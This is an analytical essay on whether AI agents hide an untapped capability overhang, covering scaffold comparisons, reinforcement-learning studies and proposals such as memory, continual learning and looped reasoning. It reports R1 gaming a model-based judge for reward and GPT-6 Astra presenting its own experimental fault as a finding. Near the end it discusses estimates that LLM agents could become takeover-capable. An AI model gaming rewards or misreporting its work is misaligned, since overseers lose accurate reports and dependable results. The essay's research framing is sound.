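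*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-executor, and one where a planner sets out the steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or asks for more work. On the harder of the two levels tested, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the Opus gap to 14 points.

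The comparison with ReAct has other weaknesses. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from better tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to limit costs. A model that can't reason at length before it acts probably gains more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the gap might well be smaller in normal use.

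The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so the difference between their scores comes only from how they organise the work. That difference was less than two points for Opus, excluding the spoiled runs. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, scored about 51% with the rater and 24% without it, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner-executor design. The organisation of the loop can therefore matter a lot, but no single arrangement was best for every model.

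Structure may also help agents recover from mistakes, an ability METR's agents lacked in 2023. When a tool returned an error on the harder tasks, the ReAct agents still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% for agents with the rater and 51% for those with the planner-executor. Starace did not establish the cause, and some of the difference reflects the structured scaffolds' higher overall accuracy.

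The largest gain is the weakest evidence of what the model could already do, because code and fixed rules produced most of the answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 wrote, raised GPT-5.4-mini from 49% to 91% on questions about what people in a story or scene believe and want. GPT-5.5 had seen 5% of the questions with their answers and worked out rules that held for the rest. Code and fixed rules then determined the answers to 86% of the questions in that run. Another scaffold, by Opus 4.7, scored 88% with code and rules supplying practically every answer, so its score hardly depended on the model and isn't evidence of the model's latent ability.

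The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are a better guide, because no stronger model contributed to them. They added 17 to 22 points. That gain isn't a clean measure either, since GPT-5.4-mini had the sample answers to learn from and moved many questions into code.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* found that scaffolds helped most where the model's original score was lowest, and interprets this as the recovery of skills that the model had but did not use reliably. The interpretation doesn't follow from the result, because code that answers questions correctly will also raise scores most where the model did worst, whether or not the model had any skill to recover.

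### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the baseline scaffolds. In METR's 2026 comparison, Claude Code and Codex were compared with scaffolds that METR had developed over years of testing, and METR's preliminary results suggest that each model was already using whichever of METR's two scaffolds suited it better. Pimpale and colleagues started from a deliberately simple scaffold, and CORE-Agent was a poor match for Opus 4.5. A large gain over a poor scaffold shows that the poor one was holding the model back, but not that improving a good scaffold would add as much again.

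A good scaffold can be simple. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, reached 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.5, while the much more elaborate OpenHands reached 77.6% with a model from the same family. With the older GPT-4o, reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold.

That narrowing fits the idea that stronger models need less help. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with fuller scaffolds running the same model. OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain from SWE-agent, another scaffold, fell from 9.6 points to 4.1. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a model that already solves most of the problems leaves less to gain.

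The pattern does not hold everywhere. On CORE-Bench, the newest model gained the most from Claude Code. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but found that on the harder tasks Opus 4.7 depended on it about as much as Haiku did. Developers have concentrated much of their training on fixing bugs, so models may now need little guidance with that task but still need it in less familiar work.

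The kind of task also matters because some tasks are much easier to turn into ordinary code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, code and rules could settle about 94% of the questions in one test, where a simple clue usually revealed the answer, but only 36% in a test built on free-form dialogue. A long research project is presumably more like the dialogue test, which would help explain why *Beyond Final Scores* found such small effects. *A^2E* (2026) ran nine scaffolds on GPT-5.6 Sol and found that their relative performance depended strongly on the test. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), which covers scientific work, swapping Codex for Claude Code had no consistent effect across four models.

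These results weaken Ladish's expectation that an improvement made for one model would carry over to the next. Simple tools do carry over, but CORE-Agent went from helping performance to hurting it within one generation of models. The leaderboard's team also pointed out that developers can train their models to suit their own scaffolds, which outsiders usually can't do. If so, an outsider is less likely to make a finished model a far more capable agent with a new scaffold alone, and a sudden gain is more likely to come from the company that trained the model.

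### Would later scaffolds reveal much more?

People still dispute whether safety tests miss abilities that a later scaffold would bring out. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Gabriel of the AI company Conjecture argued that they do. Gabriel observed that developers put far more effort into building the next model than into learning what the current one can do. When GPT-3 came out, most of the abilities it is now known for had not yet been discovered. By the time a model crosses a danger threshold in testing, Gabriel argued, its real abilities may be well past it.

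Several commenters disagreed. One thought that models' unused ability had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out most of what is easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. For messier work, this commenter proposed assuming, as a cautious upper limit, that better elicitation could make a model as good as it already is at the tasks it trained on. Using vastly more computation on each task might deliver the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but it would be impractically expensive.

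Another commenter noted that in 2024 METR worked hard on its scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The commenter took this as some evidence that even the best scaffold from three years later would not have drastically changed METR's results. Claude Opus 4 also scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, against 74% with a better scaffold. Gabriel replied that METR is not in the business of building coding agents, and pointed to the rival products Claude Code and Cursor as a sign that scaffolds are useful. Gabriel also argued that people in three years would know much more about using models, just as people in 2025 knew more than they had three years before, so being unable to name the future techniques today proves little.

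Someone in the discussion suggested a good test of how much scaffolds add, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got everything possible out of them. Results on SWE-bench Verified partly answer this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold of early 2025, while Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast only 54% by January 2026 for models in simple scaffolds. On this benchmark, improving the models for a little over a year helped more than using the best scaffold of early 2025, although a scaffold from late 2025 might have raised the older model's score further.

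CORE-Bench is the best evidence for Gabriel's view, since experienced evaluators reported little more than half of what Opus 4.5 could do. But Carlini exposed the error within about a week, using an existing product. The case shows that testers should try several scaffolds and leave a wide margin for error, which is a more modest claim than saying that some future scaffold will transform today's models. The commenter who cited METR was more worried about post-training, writing that the rise of reasoning models had been evidence of an overhang there and that it was unclear how much of it remained.

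## What reinforcement learning drew out of existing models

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their arrival in late 2024 is the closest real example of the release that Ladish warned about. Developers added a new stage of post-training to existing base models, at a small fraction of the original cost, and got far higher scores in mathematics and competitive programming. Those tasks are short, so the gains are only indirect evidence about agency.

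### Training on answers that a program can check

The new stage was reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training starts with a question that has a known answer, such as a problem from a mathematics competition. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program gives an attempt one point if the final answer is right and none if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

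The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt did compared with the other 15. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its weight is about +3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

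DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first model of this kind, without examples of good reasoning. The training program scored only the final answer and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required places. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000. Word counts don't prove that the model got better at correcting its errors, but that is the skill METR's agents lacked in 2023.

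### The same base model before and after

OpenAI announced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results on AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model. In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o did better than 11%.

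The gains were uneven. The score on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes o1's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles as modest. OpenAI didn't say which base model it started from or what the training cost, so comparing o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's results four months later make a cleaner comparison because the base model stayed the same. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The starting figure probably understates what the base model could do, because DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from it, scored 39.2%. R1, the finished product, combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

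| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces), share of human competitors beaten | 58.7% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Software engineering exercises (Aider) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

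The smallest gains were on the two software engineering tests, which most resemble an agent's work. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt took too long to evaluate. R1 also couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator.

Training R1, including the work on R1-Zero, took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training the base model took 2.664 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, about 18 times as much, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Neither figure covers the earlier research and trial runs. Even so, the cost fits Ladish's picture of a large gain from a small addition, at least in mathematics.

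Despite its low cost, nobody had taken this step in 2023, perhaps because the conditions for it were not yet in place. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three requirements for unlocking a base model's potential: hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute for reinforcement learning. A capable base model matters too. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this material helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. An older model might have failed too often for the method to work.

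### What a thousand examples can do

Another result from January 2025 suggested that the step could take even less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no reinforcement learning of their own. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing chat model, on 1,000 hard questions, each with a long worked solution from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. They then used a program to keep the model reasoning when it was about to stop, by removing its stop signal and inserting the word "Wait". This raised the score to 56.7%.

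An automatic grader marked only 54% of the worked solutions correct, which suggests that the model was learning a way of working more than facts or methods. Training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected brought no substantial further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the success with 1,000 examples as evidence that the ability to reason is already latent in a pre-trained model.

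That conclusion goes a little too far. The worked solutions came from a model that could already reason, so they may have taught the student something new. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Picking them at random, or by length or variety alone, produced AIME scores of 27–37%, compared with 50.0% for s1's chosen set. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 of R1's solutions scored 72.6%, although it also had a stronger teacher.

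The trick with "Wait" is weaker evidence than it looks. Muennighoff and colleagues plotted s1's score against the length of its reasoning and got a rising curve. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that the rise comes largely from cutting the model off early, which lowers its scores at the short end of the curve. By contrast, models that learn to reason for longer through reinforcement learning beat their earlier best scores.

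*s1* shows that once one company sells access to a reasoning model, others can give much of the same skill to their own models within an hour. A new ability could therefore spread quickly, even if the first company had to work hard to develop it.

### Many tries at the same problem

Researchers mainly use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, to test whether reinforcement learning draws out an ability the base model already had or adds a new one. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of its tries and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of its tries and never solves B. With one try per problem, its average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 tries per problem, however, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages at most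 50% because it never solves B. In this example, training makes the model much more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could solve.

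With so many tries, some right answers will be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school-level set, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. They also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that it could easily have written them itself, though they checked only two problems.

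Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate however many tries the model was given, which suggests that it added ability. That is another reason to doubt that *s1* merely unlocked ability the model already had.

Developers still test base models this way. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses pass@k with many independent attempts because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary widely between attempts. It reports that two other recent base models, from Alibaba and Nvidia, can solve difficult tasks without any examples, even when successes are rare.

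Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters after fairly modest training, and left open the important question of whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base version can do. It plausibly could, because a model that improves on medium problems may begin to solve a hard one occasionally, and the algorithm can then reinforce those successes. After enough rounds, the model might solve problems that its base version would practically never have solved. Programs that taught themselves Go through reinforcement learning found new strategies and surpassed human players. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a language model beyond its base, so the dispute was still open in mid-2026.

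If the base model does set the ceiling, the training methods of 2025 still left models far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and every trained model scored more than 40 points lower on a single try than the base model did with 256 tries. Better training might close much of this gap. But a problem counts as solved in the 256-try score if just one answer is right, even if the model couldn't have identified that answer, so some of that ability may be impossible to use.

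### Drawing reasoning out of a base model without retraining it

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model favour answers to which it already gives a high probability, a better way of choosing among those answers should help about as much. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any training. They wanted to raise the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Doing this for every possible answer is infeasible, so their program approximates it. The model writes a passage, then the program picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program tends to keep the rewrite if the model gives it a higher probability than the old version. It repeats this ten times before the model moves on to the next passage.

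With a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampling method raised the score on 500 competition problems from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems instead raised it to 78.5%. On programming problems, which that training had not covered, the sampling method scored slightly higher than the trained model (57.3% against 53.7%). Sampling this way required generating about nine times as much text per answer as ordinary use.

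A much simpler change, making the model stick more closely to its most likely next word, accounts for most of this. It brought the mathematics score to 69.0% with no extra computation. So about two-thirds of the gap between the base model and the trained one came from randomness in the base model's word choice. The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened an existing ability is strong for these small models. It is weaker for a model like R1, because the training that Karan and Du compared against was light and raised the mathematics score of one of their three models by less than a point.

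Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside the models instead. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal signals that makes it take that kind of step. They then let the base model write, and whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next word, they applied the change for the kind of step the reasoning model was taking.

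For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this method closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics tests, while nudging only 5–12% of the words. For four models fine-tuned on R1's solutions, it closed 11%. Nudges in random directions made the base models worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while fine-tuning on another model's solutions teaches it new ones. They say the low figure for the fine-tuned models might instead reflect a weakness of their method.

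The base models did not reason well on their own here, since the reasoning model still decided when to nudge them. The method also recovered less on the harder mathematics tests, where it closed only 49–60% of the gap for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving problems well, so one could fairly call it a new ability. But the overhang argument depends less on whether the ability is new than on how much it costs to add. If a developer can add it for a twentieth of the price of pre-training, it could close the agency gap quickly in either case.

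### Why long tasks are different

None of these studies tested agents, and on long tasks reliability and ability become hard to tell apart. If a base model gets each step of a project right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the project, it would complete a 100-step project about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would succeed nine times in ten. The improvement would look like greater reliability in tests of single steps, but like a new ability in tests of whole projects. An agent at work also rarely gets 128 tries, since it can't, for example, send a customer 128 versions of an email and keep the best.

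Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a far more capable agent even if it only makes a model more consistent. This is the best reason to take the results in mathematics seriously as evidence about agency.

The same arithmetic makes long tasks hard to train on. At 90% accuracy per step, 16 attempts at the 100-step project would almost always all fail, and the algorithm would learn nothing. If accuracy rose to 99%, more than a third of attempts would succeed, giving the algorithm plenty of successes to learn from. A fairly small improvement in the model could thus make training directly on long projects effective where it had been useless, which is one way that agency might rise suddenly. Developers can make this change more gradual by starting with shorter tasks or giving credit for partial progress.

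They also need a way to score the work. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that reliable scoring is difficult for tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can settle whether an answer is good. When DeepSeek used another model to judge how helpful the answers were, R1's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests fell, because it was learning to produce whatever the judging model scored highly. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 steps of the final round of training. Running a company or a research programme, Ladish's examples of agency, would be much harder to score than a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning may therefore bring out a model's skill at tasks with clear tests well before its skill at running either.

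### How quickly the gains came

To the labs training these models, the improvement looked gradual. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly as it multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning, and also rose when the model had more time to think about each problem. R1-Zero improved over thousands of training steps, with one marked jump when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers at step 8,200.

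People outside the companies saw only the finished models, so the change seemed more abrupt to them. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalls that OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3, its next major reasoning model, showed results well beyond what people had anticipated. The release was slower and, by comparison, underwhelming.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check, because companies were greatly increasing their reinforcement learning and some were also training much larger models. By August, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), progress on METR's time-horizon measure had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. The data were also consistent with a single bump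 when o3 came out and roughly normal progress after it. Greenblatt lowered the estimated probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and thought that most routes to such automation before 2028 would now need a trend-breaking advance.

One reader objected that Greenblatt was drawing too much from GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as strong as possible. That is a fair point about GPT-5, but the assessment also covered the other releases of that year. It is the most direct test so far of what happens when companies invest heavily in the method. Their progress sped up, but they saw nothing like the mid-training leap that Ladish had thought possible.

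*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, credits reinforcement learning with a larger effect. METR's updated measure had just confirmed that progress since 2024 had been about twice as fast as before. The post suggests that growth in reinforcement learning could explain this, and estimates that two years at the faster pace would put models about two years ahead of the old trend. On that reading, the overhang was large, but drawing it out took about two years. The post also mentions a rival explanation from Ord, that models improved mainly because companies let them use more computation on each task.

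Under either explanation, the faster pace should be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training, so companies could multiply it quickly without spending much. A developer that started from DeepSeek's proportions could increase it 18-fold before it cost as much as pre-training. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore projected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Greenblatt thought progress might also slow because reinforcement learning could bring diminishing returns when the underlying pre-trained model stays the same.

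The first results of 2026 were mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did remarkably well on METR's usual measure, the 50% time horizon, which suggested no slowdown. But readers of the post noticed that at an 80% success rate the model lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, as if the burst had ended with o3, and some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. Agents kept improving through the year, but scaffolds and tools improved too, so the agents' progress doesn't show how much reinforcement learning was still drawing out of the models.

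## Which missing pieces a new design might supply

By late 2026, tests with clear right answers revealed little about what agents still lacked. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. But when the research group Epoch AI gave the model its staff's ordinary work, the results were not good enough to use without corrections.

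### What agents still got wrong

Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee, and a model's score was the share of that list its work met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

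That doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements, and someone still has to find the faults in the rest. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer drew a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. They are improving, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

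In November, Hong tested six newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

METR saw a similar split between checkable and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can verify, but still thought full automation of AI research unlikely. That judgment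 rested partly on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the summary.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2, which describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology work. The model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) also writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

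GPT-6 Astra may have misread its experiment because it had never learned from making that mistake before, because it didn't think long enough about where the missing answers came from, or because it is bad at telling a real finding from a fault. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The chart failure is more informative. A better memory could have given Fable 5.1 more examples, but the model was already failing to use the ones in front of it.

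### Memory that outlasts the prompt

A lasting memory lets an agent keep some material outside its crowded prompt. In the simplest version, the scaffold gives the model a folder of files. The model writes down what it has tried and decided, the scaffold clears old material from the prompt, and the model opens the relevant file when it needs that information again. A more ambitious version builds the memory into the model, which learns during training what to save and when to look it up.

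Better context management would help most with agents that lose track of a project or repeat a failed approach. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) provides a rare separate measurement of its effect. In an internal test of agents that search for information, automatically clearing old tool results from the prompt improved performance by 29%. Adding a file-based memory brought the improvement to 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from clearing old results, which fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make fewer errors when the scaffold drops earlier turns.

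Memory of this kind requires few resources and works with existing models, as the overhang argument requires. But the model has to select what to record and later identify which old notes apply. Both tasks take the judgment that Epoch and METR found lacking. An agent that mistakes a fault in its experiment for a discovery will save the false result and may base later work on it.

Keeping notes is also different from acquiring a skill. A learner driver can fill a notebook with advice and still stall the car. A language model can follow written advice better than a new driver can, but the advice has to fit in the prompt, and the model has to apply it afresh every time.

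### Learning on the job

Continual learning would change the model itself, so that it keeps skills and facts from its work after deployment. An agent might finish a week of tasks, collect the corrections people made, and train on them overnight. The next day it would no longer need to look them up.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that learning on the job is the main missing piece, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with routine work such as editing transcripts, and found them decent at it but unable to improve with feedback as an employee would. Patel argues that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

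Learning from past projects could matter a great deal for long tasks, because halving an agent's error rate roughly doubles the length of project it can finish. If each of three rounds of learning halved the error rate, the agent could finish projects about eight times as long. A frozen model would not improve, however many projects it worked on. The halving is an assumption, and feedback in real work is often too vague or too late to produce it.

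The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting: training on new material tends to damage what a model already knows, because the same internal numbers store many things at once. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced this damage by giving a model a large table of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any given word. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts use much more heavily than ordinary text does. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with other methods, and its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after a common lighter form of fine-tuning.

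This is progress on forgetting, but the model was learning facts, which are much easier to isolate than a skill such as knowing when an experiment has gone wrong. An 11% loss would also be serious if it recurred with every update. And the method needs a model that has the table of slots, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to existing models that lack one.

A model capable of continual learning would probably also spread what it learns faster than people do, because a company could run many copies in different jobs and combine their lessons. Patel argues that such a model might quickly become superintelligent in practice, even without further improvements to its algorithm. This is perhaps the strongest argument that supplying a single missing piece could cause a jump in capability, but it depends on lessons from different jobs combining well. Two offices may want opposite things from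 the same kind of report, and a model trained on both sets of corrections could get worse at writing it for either office.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

Today's reasoning models do much of their thinking in words. To produce each word, a model passes its internal state, a long list of numbers, through a fixed stack of layers. It then picks a word, adds it to the text, and starts again at the bottom of the stack. A choice among 100,000 words carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state can hold thousands of numbers. The model can still access its earlier calculations, but only the chosen word goes back to the bottom of the stack for further processing.

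There are two main ways to let a model do more steps of calculation without writing them out. A developer can feed the model's internal state back in as if it were the next word, or loop the layers so that the model runs the same stack several times before it picks a word. Either method might fix failures on problems that need a search through many possibilities. Gai and colleagues argue that a model with a fixed number of layers can't always do such a search in one pass.

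*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested the feedback method on GPT-2, a small early model. With this method, the model solved 97.0% of logic puzzles that require searching a network of linked facts, against 77.5% when it reasoned in words. It did worse on school mathematics problems, solving 34.1% against 42.9%. The method is attractive for search partly because an internal state can keep several possible next steps open, while a written word usually commits the model to one.

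Work on looping has advanced further. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on a wide range of tests. The looped models stored no more knowledge than ordinary models of their size but were better at combining it, which is close to what an agency overhang would need. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) then showed that developers can convert an existing model to a looped one with further training. For the same compute, this gave better results than training the original design further. If the conversion works as well at the largest scale, companies could add looping to models they already own at low cost.

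A leading company may already have taken this step. Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped" but doesn't explain how much the model loops or what the looping contributes. The model's near-perfect puzzle scores are consistent with a design that is good at search. But the same model mistook its own token limit for a research finding, so light looping did not prevent that kind of failure.

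### Herd's case for adding parts to language models

The alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued for years that language models need a few more parts rather than a replacement. When someone suggested in an earlier online exchange that the many attempts to build agents had probably used up much of the agency overhang, Herd replied that the overhang remained because almost none of those attempts had worked. Herd added that the public projects had put little effort into memory or executive function (the processes that set goals, direct attention and check progress). Herd therefore predicted a discontinuity, though perhaps a less sharp one, because an agent might partly work before it worked very well.

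People's quick, unreflective answers are often poor. They do better when they slow down, remember what went wrong last time, divide a problem into parts and check the result. Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, says that humans relying on quick thinking are fairly weak at coming up with new insights and at telling good ideas from bad ones. If so, a language model's poor quick answers don't show that it can't support a capable agent. The model may produce good enough thoughts but need other systems to direct and correct them. Herd estimated a chance of about 60% that agents built on language models would be the first AI able to take over from humanity, and thought this would not require a breakthrough.

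Reinforcement learning has since confirmed part of this by training existing models to check their own work, which took little compute. Herd counts both training and scaffolding as ways to build these skills, so the success of reasoning models is evidence for the view even though it didn't come from a separate executive module.

The prediction of a discontinuity has been less accurate so far. Companies have worked hard on products that plan, keep notes and check results, and the agents have improved gradually over many releases. Starace's comparison of scaffolds is the closest to a direct test of added executive functions, and in it the rater made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's results. A strong model may already perform many of these functions itself. Lasting memory remains less developed, so Herd could still be right that improving it would bring one large gain, though the Anthropic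 figures don't show one yet.

### Byrnes's case for a different design

Steven Byrnes, an Astera Institute researcher who studies the brain to help make AI safe, expects the jump to come instead from a way of building intelligence that nobody has found yet. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) that this method is fairly simple and far more powerful than today's. ("Foom" is an old nickname for a very fast rise to superintelligence.) He thinks language models will level off before they become that powerful. The summary of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) also reports this view.

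Humans invented writing, calculus and spacecraft with much the same cortex (the brain's outer layer) as their distant ancestors, and without earlier spacecraft designs to learn from. So some learning method can reach that level from modest amounts of experience, on hardware that fits in a skull. If engineers found a comparable method, Byrnes expects that training it would take "frighteningly little" compute.

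Byrnes argues that the new design would give little warning. A language model is useful early because it learns by imitating human text. It can produce a decent essay on a subject it understands poorly, because many people have written decent essays on it. A system that learns for itself would lack this help and would look like a toy until it understood the world well enough to work things out. Byrnes thinks that a system able to do that would already be most of the way to superintelligence. He guesses that once such a design first looks impressive, it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach AI that is much better and faster than people at nearly everything. A small team could do this in months, before outsiders noticed.

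Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017, although nothing in nature had prevented them from thinking of it earlier. The objection that somebody would have found a new agent design by now, which Byrnes anticipates, is therefore weak. Another objection is that language-model agents will discover the new design before people do, so it would arrive as part of a process people are already watching.

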